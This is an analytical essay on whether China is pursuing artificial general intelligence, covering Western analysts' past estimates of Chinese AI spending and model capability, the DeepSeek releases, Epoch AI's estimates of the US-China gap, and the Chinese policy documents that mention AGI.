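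The simulator is a virtual society of millions of simulated people, which its developers build from data on individuals, groups and public services. They give the simulated people values to act on, then test a policy and watch how the society responds. Officials could use it to monitor people's movements and get early warning of trouble. The developers also expect the AI to learn from these interactions in a way that an LLM can't learn from a fixed body of text, and they hope AGI will emerge. Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. Hannas and his co-authors fear an AI that has absorbed the Communist Party's values and becomes more intelligent by governing the people it learns from.

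Their report shows that well-connected scientists say they are building AGI, that they have institutions for the work, and that they have finished a first version of their simulator. Much of this evidence comes from the developers and from officials who want Wuhan to look advanced, and the report does not test whether the simulator learns anything general.

It is also unclear whether Wuhan's programme is a national priority. Hannas and his co-authors write of "plans for a nationwide rollout", but most of their evidence for one is indirect. They quote a slogan about serving the whole country, which comes from the website of the Institute of Automation's Wuhan offshoot, not from the simulator's builders. They note that Beijing usually tries out technology in one place first, and that Wuhan has been the starting point at least twice before. But governments run pilots partly so they can drop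 the ones that fail, and the report's recommendations make a wider rollout depend on success. To confirm state backing, they quote a guide from China's main science-funding agency, but the passage calls for realistic simulations of interacting agents and doesn't mention Wuhan. Spending figures would help, but The Washington Times (2025), covering a presentation by CSET's analysts, reported that it was difficult to determine how much China spends on alternative routes to AGI.

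Zhu doesn't speak for the whole Chinese industry, either. In an interview summarised in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he urged Chinese companies to take a different course from America's reliance on data and computing. This suggests that they weren't already doing so. Zhang Chi, who worked at BIGAI before building language models at ByteDance, partly agreed with Zhu in an interview with Chang Che, *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, but said that in practice scaling up data was "the only method that works across this entire field".

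### Robots as a road to AGI

The evidence that Beijing cares about embodied AI, which learns by acting through a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body, is much better. Its advocates say that an LLM is trained only on descriptions of the world, whereas a robot can try something, measure the result and adjust, and many robots can share what they learn.

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) brings together a timeline of official announcements, statements by leading scientists, a list of research centres from Beijing to Chengdu and counts of papers in two databases. Premier Li Qiang included embodied AI in the government's annual work report for the first time in March 2025, and that October the Party's Central Committee marked it for faster development. The city of Beijing planned to deploy about 10,000 robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.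 In 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied systems, in which the highest grade is AGI.

So embodied AI is a national priority, but the Wuhan report couldn't show that the simulator was one. It is less clear that AGI is the reason embodied AI is a priority. Most of the government plans on the timeline are about robots, chips and industrial clusters. In *Embodied AI*, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment pointed to China's sluggish economy and ageing population as problems that such machines might solve. Analysts at MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, listed AGI among the benefits Chinese policymakers see, but qualified it with "possibly". A government facing a labour shortage would want capable robots whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

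China's scientists are more explicit than its plans, and several of the most prominent call embodiment the best or only way to AGI. Some of them have a commercial interest in saying so. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* concedes that the chief executive of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) described his route to AGI just before the company went public. But company founders, academics and scientists close to the state describe much the same route, and the author doubts that coordinated messaging explains this. Their agreement is a good reason to think the belief is sincere, but it doesn't show that the Politburo shares it.

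The number of papers is weaker evidence. It rose steeply until mid-2025, but researchers may have been putting a fashionable label on work they were already doing. Tsinghua University, which published the most, had only 43 papers in almost four years. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge two larger uncertainties, which are how well skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world and whether the research will produce anything more than better robots.

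### Why observers might have missed it

In the December report, Hannas and his co-authors blame the way the West studies China, which they say depends on "a few language-capable analysts" who make forays into the published literature, and on "goodwill visits to China".

The first complaint has the most evidence. Hannas told Kuo that China has a dedicated organisation for collecting and analysing foreign scientific publications, while the United States has none. The little capacity the United States does have mostly serves secret collection, which he considers the least productive way to follow foreign science. He ran such work at the CIA and is well placed to judge, although he and Chang have an interest in governments paying for more of it. In 2022 his team found almost no data-driven research by American or European observers on China's work towards general AI, especially research based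 on Chinese-language sources.

But a shortage of people who read Chinese explains ignorance better than understatement, since many who couldn't read the 2017 plan exaggerated it. It also can't explain why people who do read Chinese disagree. Chan, Sheehan and the analysts at MERICS work from Chinese sources too, and CSET's own staff have translated the central term in different ways. Afra's *Topology of "China AI"* traces some underestimates to the old prejudice that the Chinese only copy, which hawks are more likely to hold than people who go to Beijing for talks.

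The complaint about goodwill visits has some support. *What is AGI*, a Geopolitechs piece by a participant in many dialogues between Chinese, American and European experts, describes official Chinese statements as more cautious about AGI than the talk in America. Hsu's report that there was no race, which Gwern passed on, also came from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. So a visitor could easily come home with a moderate impression, though the officials' caution may be sincere. To show that such visits caused an error, critics would need to find an analyst who heard the moderate version, trusted it over contrary documents and got China wrong.

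Some also suspect that analysts go easy on Beijing because they fear losing visas and interviews, or because they don't want to feed hostility towards China. Both motives are plausible, and people in other fields have censored themselves for such reasons. For research on Chinese AI, though, these suspicions are only assertions. Supporting them would take evidence such as a softened draft or a researcher's admission, since a mild conclusion may simply be what the analyst found. Hannas and his co-authors rely on neither suspicion in the December report.

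### The engagement precedent

The idea that friendly experts get China wrong is older than the argument about AI. In "The China Reckoning", a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, both former Obama administration officials, argued that American policymakers had for decades expected too much of engagement. Policymakers had assumed that trade would open up China's economy and eventually its politics, and that membership of international institutions would give Beijing a stake in the existing order. Rush Doshi went further in *The Long Game* (2021), using Party texts, leaders' speeches and memoirs to argue that China had been trying to displace American power since the end of the Cold War. In his account, China began by quietly blunting American influence, started building its own in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended the effort worldwide from about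 2016. All three men later worked in the Biden administration.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a China scholar at Harvard, disputed this history in 2019, replying that critics of engagement had misdescribed what its supporters were trying to achieve. Even if Campbell and Ratner were right, the mistake they describe was a prediction that contact with the West would change China. Chan, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make a claim about what Beijing wants now, which other researchers can check against its plans and budgets. They may be wrong, but they aren't repeating that mistake. A person can also want an agreement with Beijing on AI without expecting China to become liberal, just as American presidents signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union without expecting it to reform.

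Doshi's method applies to AI better than his conclusion does. He gave most weight to texts from the top of the Party, then checked them against what China did with its navy, trade and diplomacy. By that standard, an institute director's speech in Wuhan is weak evidence and the Central Committee's choice of embodied AI is much stronger, though it would still need matching behaviour to show that the goal was AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* attempts this kind of reading and concludes that AGI is now an explicit policy goal.

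The precedent is also awkward for some hawks who might cite it. Campbell and Ratner thought American pressure had failed to change China, just as American friendliness had, and they called for more humility about what either could achieve. Their argument is a reason to doubt that chip controls will end the threat.

### Accusations of serving Beijing

By 2026 some commentators had gone from calling their opponents naive to saying they served China, knowingly or not. In *The US-China AI war heats up* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Michael Rosen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that Beijing appeared to be orchestrating a campaign against American data centres through Senator Bernie Sanders.

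Rosen's evidence was a discussion about the existential threat of AI that Sanders held on Capitol Hill in late April. The speakers included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, accused Sanders of inviting foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI. But Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data centres in March, and he objected to the power of technology billionaires and to the damage AI might do to democracy and the environment. He did not need Beijing's influence to reach those views, and the event shows only that he wanted an American audience to hear Chinese scientists.

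In November, after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Discussing AI safety with a Tsinghua professor seems no less respectable than discussing it with Xi.

The accusations against local opponents of data centres were cruder. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, quoted Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, who blamed some of the opposition on "foreign-sourced dark money", and a fund manager who suspected that the Chinese Communist Party was paying for a campaign. Brumfiel found that wealthy investors were naming opponents they could not link directly to China. Kevin O'Leary, the television personality and lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, claimed to have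 "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of a protest were proxies for the Chinese government. According to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

However, someone in China has tried to influence the argument over data centres. In June 2026, OpenAI said it had banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against them. A private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients probably ran the accounts. In August, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported on roughly 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm, but also cited polls showing that opposition was already widespread.

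A few hundred fake accounts can't explain the shift in American opinion on data centres that Masley (2026) describes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. In August 2025 a poll found American voters evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 21 per cent were in favour and 71 per cent against. Masley examines each claim of Chinese influence and finds most of them weak. The most substantial concerns a billionaire, described by Masley as aligned with the Party, who funds fringe American groups. Some of these groups have campaigned against data centres and helped to block them in one or two places. This deserves investigation, because money and organisers can decide a local planning fight in a way that posts from fake accounts can't, but it doesn't make the residents who took part Chinese proxies.

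In remarks that appear in CSET's *China's Next Level AI Could Overtake US*, Hannas told *Newsweek* that "pouring billions more into data centers" wasn't enough and that the United States needed competing approaches. If he is right about how China might reach AGI, people who treat every blocked data centre as a victory for Beijing are focusing on the wrong thing.

### The engagement-minded reply

Engagement-minded analysts can answer that they never hid China's ambitions. Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, says he does not mean to suggest "naïveté about Chinese strategic ambitions". A month before CSET published its report on embodied AI, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi wrote that lasting leadership in the field could support China's military power and put it ahead in the race to AGI. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described a state with large, long-term plans for AI, but they think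 those plans are aimed at economic development. People who don't favor dialogue have reached similar conclusions. *China's AI Strategy*, published by AEI, where Rosen is a fellow, also argues that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI.

This answers the charge of concealment well, but it doesn't cover everyone. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that several AI experts insisted for a long time that China, including its laboratories, was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. They were wrong about the laboratories. DeepSeek says it is dedicated to making AGI a reality, and according to ChinaTalk, Western observers have tended to treat it as the only Chinese laboratory with that aim when there are others. In 2026 a contributor to The Wire China wrote that two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had shocked people who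 took Beijing's interest in applications to mean that Chinese companies had given up on the frontier. By then, Hannas and Chang had been warning about Chinese work on AGI for years.

The government's own aims are harder to establish. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in his 2025 paper that he could not see into China's defence sector, as the introduction to *PLA Daily Translation* notes. Hannas and Chang work from published sources, so they mostly can't see into it either.

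## How well the research judged China's capabilities

Claims about capability are easier to check than claims about aims. Anyone can test a released model, and a dated forecast eventually proves right or wrong. Western writers have made enough dated claims about Chinese AI since 2017 to compare with what happened. The clearest overstatements were about money, and the clearest understatements were about how good China's models were or would soon be.

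### Counting the money

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said at a breakfast event that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't explain how she got these figures. She also didn't say that the money was the government's or that it was for research, but commentators soon wrote as if she had. A 2019 op-ed in The Hill compared her $70 billion forecast for the whole country with the $4 billion that the Pentagon alone planned to spend on AI research.

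Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, traced this confusion and made their own estimate for CSET. They started from China's Ministry of Finance accounts, which recorded $63 billion of public research and development in 2018. The accounts don't give a figure for AI, so they estimated its share from programmes that publish more detail. A keyword search of grants from China's main funder of basic science put AI at about 3 per cent of the money. For applied research, they went through 594 project descriptions in national funding calls and found 22 that clearly concerned AI, or 85 if robots and anything "smart" were included. After allowing for how much money each call offered, they estimated AI's share at 3 to 10 per cent.

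Military research was harder to estimate because the ministry doesn't itemise it. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all the science spending left unexplained in the accounts was military and that about 60 per cent of it was research, then applied similar percentages. Their 2018 total was between $2 billion and $8.4 billion. They had very little confidence in the exact figures and asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude, which was a few billion dollars, perhaps close to ten, and almost certainly not tens of billions. The US government was planning to spend a similar amount.

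Acharya and Arnold also showed how an honest reader of Chinese announcements could arrive at a much higher estimate of spending. Chinese governments run "guidance funds", which are state-backed venture capital funds, and 48 of these that might plausibly invest in AI had announced targets totalling $628 billion. But the funds had probably raised no more than a third of that. Even if they invested a fifth of the money raised every year, which would be unusually fast, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018, and most of the funds covered many technologies besides AI. Acharya and Arnold's upper-bound estimate for investment in AI businesses was $2 billion to $8 billion, little of which would have paid for research. Three months earlier, *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019), written at a research institute that works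 for the Pentagon, had also complained that it was unclear how much of the announced money anyone was spending.

A security think tank, in its first year, presented the Chinese threat as smaller than a general had. Acharya and Arnold thanked Huey-Meei Chang, Hannas's co-author, among others, for their help.

Congress still heard large figures for Chinese AI spending. In July 2023, Alexandr Wang told the House subcommittee that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. government on AI", according to *AI*, a report of the hearing by AFCEA, a defence-electronics association. Time, and later Transformer, described this as China spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools, which changed a comparison between governments into one between countries.

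Wang's source doesn't support the narrower claim either. In a written statement to the Senate, Wang again attributed the 2023 spending to China's government. He cited *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It relays a forecast by the market research firm IDC that spending in China's AI industry would reach $14.75 billion. That figure covers the whole market, including spending by banks and shops. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) gave the United States more than half of the world total, which is more than five times the forecast for China.

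Wang's ratio may have come from dividing the Chinese market, $14.75 billion, by the US government's planned AI research budget for 2020, about $5 billion, which gives almost three. This is a guess, but it would be the same mistake that the op-ed in The Hill made with Jamieson's number.

Chinese governments may nonetheless spend more on AI than American ones do. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence, judges this likely as of 2025, but also finds that private investment in the United States vastly outweighs private investment in China. Wang could have told the subcommittee that Beijing was probably outspending Washington by an unknown amount, but he would also have had to say that American companies were outspending both governments.

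### "Years, not months"

The best-known understatement is "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", which Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. They were trying to correct overstatements by Sam Altman, who had warned the Senate that regulation might let China get ahead, and by others who said similar things. They argued that the United States could regulate AI without giving China the lead, because Chinese language models were well behind, Chinese developers depended on American research and chips, and Beijing's own rules were holding its companies back.

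The *Foreign Affairs* article had decent evidence for all three premises. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had impressed Western journalists because it had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as GPT-3. But its developers had combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only recorded demonstrations when it launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT. Chinese researchers told the authors that their models were at least two or three years behind. Of the Chinese models whose chips the authors could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones. The authors also thought that Chinese laboratories progressed more easily by following the leaders, and would slow down if the leaders did.

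Their best-known sentence is about the size of the gap: "China trails years, not months, behind its international competitors." This was close to the consensus at the time. Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report, later used scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. Executives in China were no more optimistic than the critics in Washington. In early 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that China was at least two years behind in generative AI. A reporter for Fortune (2024) agreed after visiting Shanghai's main AI conference that July.

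However, contrary evidence appeared within five months. In November 2023 L-Squared and Zhang, in *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, tested three Chinese chatbots and GPT-4 on tasks a Chinese office worker might have, such as editing English, summarising a transcript and looking up recent events. Two of the Chinese models did badly. Ernie summarised an interview about Kenya as a comparison of North and South Tasmania. But Kimi, from the seven-month-old company Moonshot AI, came close to GPT-4 on everything except English editing and political questions. L-Squared and Zhang wrote that this cast doubt on the *Foreign Affairs* claim. Their results were too weak to refute it, since they called their own method "far from rigorous" and GPT-4 was still 17 points ahead on a Chinese leaderboard. But the results did justify more tests, which they complained hardly anyone was running.

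Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has since worked out how far behind Chinese models were. From 2023 on, the average gap was seven months, and the widest was 14. The *Foreign Affairs* article was right that China was behind but wrong to put the gap in years rather than months, even at its widest. That same month, Ding gave a more precise figure of one and a half to two years for GPT-3.

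### What survived DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. According to Gordon (2025), in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*, R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had released only a few months before. DeepSeek also said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost $6 million, a fraction of what American companies were spending. (That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips.) Investors wiped more than $1 trillion off technology stocks.

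Ding told Gordon that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong", meaning China's ability to produce breakthroughs at the frontier. He thought the gap had begun to close in the autumn of 2024, when Chinese companies were getting good results from smaller models that they could train more efficiently. Since at least July 2019, when he spoke to Vanian (2019) for *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, he had been saying that people exaggerated China's prowess. He was largely right for several years, which may have made it harder to notice when the situation changed.

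Ding's explanation for China's lag has held up better than his estimate of the lag. In 2023 he said that laboratories such as Alibaba's and Tencent's had to meet targets for making money, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment. DeepSeek had no such targets and no venture capital, because its parent company funded it. The theory was sound, but Ding applied it to the big companies he could see, and his review of 26 Chinese models covered only 2020 to 2022. He also said that open-source techniques weren't available to Chinese companies, but by November 2023 a Chinese start-up had built a model on the design of Llama, which Meta releases for free.

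The premise that Chinese models lag is still true, but they lag by only months. This matters to the argument because spending six months on safety tests would take up little of a two-year US lead but most of a seven-month one.

China also still depends on American technology, mostly chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said before R1 came out that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. Dependence on American ideas is harder to judge. DeepSeek did enough original work that it is no longer accurate to say China only copies. But American companies and the White House now accuse Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to American models and training their own models on the answers. If they are right, Chinese laboratories still rely on American work, though they have been able to stay very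 close behind.

Beijing's rules have slowed Chinese companies less than researchers expected. Censorship does restrict what the models will do. L-Squared and Zhang found that ChatGLM, one of the models they tested, wouldn't summarise an article from the Communist Party's own theory journal, or polish a hospital's description of itself that mentioned the Cultural Revolution. But a model can refuse political topics and still be good at other tasks, such as writing code. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found the best Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger the censors, and Recorded Future's analysts think the rules delay only developers making products for the public. Ding partly expected this in 2023, when he predicted that officials would soften the draft rules and that companies would turn to business customers.

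R1 did not refute the authors' conclusion about American regulation, though people sometimes talk as if it did. Congress hadn't passed the kind of law they had in mind, so such a law can't have caused China to narrow the gap. But the authors did lose their easiest reason for thinking that regulation would be safe, which was the gap between American and Chinese models. Anyone making the same case now has to rely on something more durable, such as America's advantage in chips.

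### A list of failed predictions

Some people wanted more admissions like Ding's. In 2025 a member of LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, posted *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, which listed predictions by prominent members and others. The poster thought these showed a pattern of underestimating China's technical ability and its interest in AI, and complained that almost nobody had admitted it. The list quoted Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns against building superintelligence, as saying that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". It also included a member's claim that China had neither the resources to compete on AGI nor any interest in doing so.

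Several people on the list objected in the comments. Garrison Lovely said he had questioned the USCC's evidence in his article, not made a prediction. He conceded that the part of Gwern's comment about what Chinese companies could do hadn't held up well. Leahy said his remark was two years old and had been accurate when he made it. He compared the poster to someone in 2008 mocking a person for having said in 2006 that there was no recession.

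Leahy's comparison is only partly apt. "There is no recession" describes the present, but "no appreciable risk" is partly about the future, and people listen to a podcast about AI risk to find out what is coming. Lovely's objection is much stronger. The poster had confused claims about whether China could build good models with claims about whether its government was racing, and DeepSeek was a test of only the former.

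Another commenter argued that the predictions had rested on two premises, that China was short of compute and that the Party cared about stability, and that both were still true. This commenter also said that everyone had expected China to follow fast. But the prediction of "years, not months" doesn't describe fast following, so not everyone had. Another objection was that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before V3, and that the only correct forecast available would have been that some unknown Chinese laboratory would eventually do something impressive. That is true, although a forecaster could have said that and put a probability on it.

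The list gives useful examples, but we can't use it to estimate how often people were wrong, because the poster looked for failures in only one direction. The poster also made the opposite mistake in the comments by saying that China was now in the lead, although no Chinese model had led by Epoch AI's measure.

### The claims side by side

The table includes some claims that proved accurate and some that nobody can judge yet. It covers only a selection of claims, so the number of errors of each kind doesn't mean much.

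| Who | When | Claim | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeraLinn Jamieson, US Air Force | July 2018 | Spending on AI in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020 | IDC's forecasts put the Chinese market near $15 billion in 2023, on a narrow definition | Overstated |
| Acharya and Arnold | December 2019 | China's public AI research spending in 2018 was a few billion dollars | China publishes no total to check it against | None shown |
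| NSCAI | March 2021 | China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends held | Every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American; the deadline is 2031 | Undecided |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | Chinese language models were years behind, not months | The widest gap since 2023 was 14 months | Understated |
| Ding | June 2023 | Open-source techniques weren't available to Chinese companies | A Chinese start-up was using Llama's design by November | Understated |
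| Alexandr Wang | July 2023 | China's government would spend three times as much on AI as America's | His source covered China's whole market, and the American market was over five times larger | Overstated |
| L-Squared and Zhang | November 2023 | The best Chinese model was not far behind GPT-4 for office work | The gap since 2023 has averaged seven months | About right |
| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Early 2024 | China was at least two years behind in generative AI | R1 matched o1 within about a year | Understated |

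The errors about money all came from comparing a large total, such as a market forecast or a fund's target, with a much smaller American figure that measured something else. Reading the footnote was enough to catch the mistake. The errors about models were more forgivable, because they came from measuring a real gap and expecting it to last.

Most of these errors also supported the author's argument. Wang sold AI to the Pentagon and wanted the Pentagon to do more with it, and the *Foreign Affairs* article called for Congress to regulate AI. Tsai's error is harder to explain this way, because Alibaba sells the models he underrated.

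The two most accurate entries are each by a pair of researchers who did tedious work. One pair read hundreds of project descriptions, and the other pasted the same prompts into four chatbots. Both pairs warned that their results were rough.

### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many months Chinese models trail American ones by combining many benchmarks into one capability score and finding when an American model first reached a given Chinese model's score. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro released in spring 2025 scored 144.0, so V3.2 was about eight months behind it. But the uncertainty on V3.2's score runs from 141 to 147. An American model had reached 141 by January 2025, and none passed 147 until July, so the lag could have been anywhere from about five to ten months.

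Later estimates are similar. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, disagreed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with the council's president, Froman (2026). He put China six to eight months behind overall, and cited a joint test by the American and British governments that found K3 about six months behind in hacking ability. McGuire uses the gap to argue for cutting Chinese companies off from American chips, but his figure is close to that of Epoch AI, which isn't arguing for a policy.

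The American government's tests have critics too. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated a DeepSeek model. In a forum thread about the results, titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter thought DeepSeek had probably tuned its model for public benchmarks, so that it did worse on questions it couldn't have seen. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. Secret questions are the best defence against a company that trains for the test, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them.

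The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the Arena scores of the best American and Chinese models. Because the Arena scale has no meaningful zero, that percentage is less informative than how often people would prefer the American model. If the leading score is around 1,500, then 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and by the standard formula for such ratings the leader would win about 56 per cent of comparisons. A 300-point lead, like GPT-4's in May 2023, means winning about 85 per cent. So ordinary users can now barely tell the best Chinese and American models apart. But they mostly ask ordinary questions, and a model that is just as good at writing emails may still be six months behind at breaking into computer networks.

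Measures that ignore model quality give much more lopsided results, and some of them favour China. In the summer of 2026, when K3 came out, China was about six to eight months behind in model quality but much further behind in computing power. Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, estimated that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. Leading figures in the Chinese industry described an even larger gap, saying that American infrastructure is ten to a hundred times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. China was level with the United States or ahead in downloads of open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run.

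All of these answers are correct, and they fit together. A country with a seventh of the compute can stay within months of the frontier if it follows closely, because copying a result takes less computing than finding it. Such a country is also likely to give its models away, since it lacks the data centres to serve the whole world itself. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how open-weight models quickly became central to AI in China after the chip controls and ChatGPT arrived within weeks of each other in 2022. Gordon reports that by March 2025 the ten best-performing models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were all built on Alibaba's.

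Download counts make China look stronger than it is in one respect, because the best American models are closed and nobody can download them. Running a downloaded model also takes hardware. K3 is too big for a laptop and needs specialised data-centre chips, nearly all of which, McGuire points out, come from American companies. Downloads are the right measure of whose models the world's programmers build on, but compute is a much better measure of who could run a million AI agents at once, and the United States is far ahead in compute.

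People also often misuse investment figures when comparing the two countries. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion it counted in China. These figures exclude state funding, so they exaggerate the difference, though probably not by enough to change who is ahead. Stanford also reports that China has nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents and nine times as many new industrial robots as the United States. An author could therefore alarm or reassure Congress by choosing which of these figures to cite.

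It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. McGuire says that China isn't falling further behind, while Tang Jie of Zhipu warned at a conference in Beijing that the gap might be widening. Both could be right, because models now improve more in the same number of months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or about eight points, according to Epoch AI. That is about the same number of points as separated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024, from the original GPT-4, which was 19 months older. A laboratory that is four months behind in 2026 may therefore be as far behind in capability as one that was a year and a half behind in 2024.

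These comparisons cover only released models. By the summer of 2026, the leading American companies were withholding their most advanced models, so the American lead is probably larger than public tests show. Chinese companies may be withholding models too, but they have less reason to, because they win users and attention by releasing new ones.

Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a less than 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. McGuire told Froman that the American lead would be larger by the summer of 2027.

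## What China's leaders are aiming for

China trails the United States by a few months in AI and has a seventh of its compute, but model tests can't show whether it is racing to build AGI. What Chinese leaders tell their own officials to do, and what they fund, is better evidence. Since 2017, most of this has concerned using AI in the economy. But some official documents also call for 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, whose meaning is disputed, and analysts disagree about how much weight to give it.

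### Plans for using AI

In August 2025 the State Council published the AI+ Initiative, a plan to use AI in science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan's targets are for the use of new smart devices and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets without building more capable models.

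The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 continues in the same direction. In Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a Party theory magazine, Yang Jianlei quotes a key passage on AI from the plan. The planners want to use China's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many places to apply AI to "deepen and expand" AI+ and bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. Yang describes AI in Marxist terms as a new tool of production, and says people don't really want a second kind of mind. Yet Yang also praises China's "new whole-nation system", which a crash programme to build AGI would use. The system lets the state concentrate its efforts and protect long, risky basic research.

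Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In its commentary on his speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua calls AI a new engine of economic growth and a "trusted tool" that people must keep safe and controllable.

These texts are the best support for Kyle Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They are also consistent with *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China, which contrasts China's "long-term developmental goals" with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and the China researcher Selina Xu discussed a similar contrast on *Is the US really in an AI race with China*, a podcast about whether the two countries have the same goal. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+”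 Policy* goes further in its introduction to the panel, treating large-scale adoption as the main difference between China's path and those of Europe and the United States.

A government that cares mostly about adoption can still be a fierce competitor. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, wants the state to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. American officials could reasonably worry about that regardless of their views on AGI.

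### Jamestown's case for AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the fullest argument for the other reading in October 2025. It argued that Beijing's strategy has two parts that reinforce each other. Using AI across the economy earns money and political legitimacy. Frontier research gives China control of technology that foreigners could otherwise withhold, and opens the way to AGI. If this is right, finding more plans to use AI in factories and hospitals wouldn't refute it, because such plans are half of the strategy.

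Jamestown supports this with passages from seven or eight years of Chinese policy. The main ones are below, each with a note on whether the quoted words include the disputed term.

| Source of the passage | Words that Jamestown quotes, in its translation | Includes 通用人工智能? |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, July 2017 | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | Yes |
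| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers" | No |
| Beijing city government, May 2023 | "exploring new paths toward AGI" | Yes |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" | No |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | "general large models and industry-specific large models" | No |
| AI+ Initiative, August 2025 | "model-as-a-service, agent-as-a-service" | No |

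The city of Beijing and other local governments wanted what they called 通用人工智能, usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In 2020, Beijing and two national ministries backed Zhu Songchun's institute, BIGAI. Anhui province had a three-year plan for AGI and held a competition that drew more than 300 teams. In April 2025, Shanghai issued a notice that divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. These efforts are strong evidence against the claim that no part of the Chinese state is interested in AGI.

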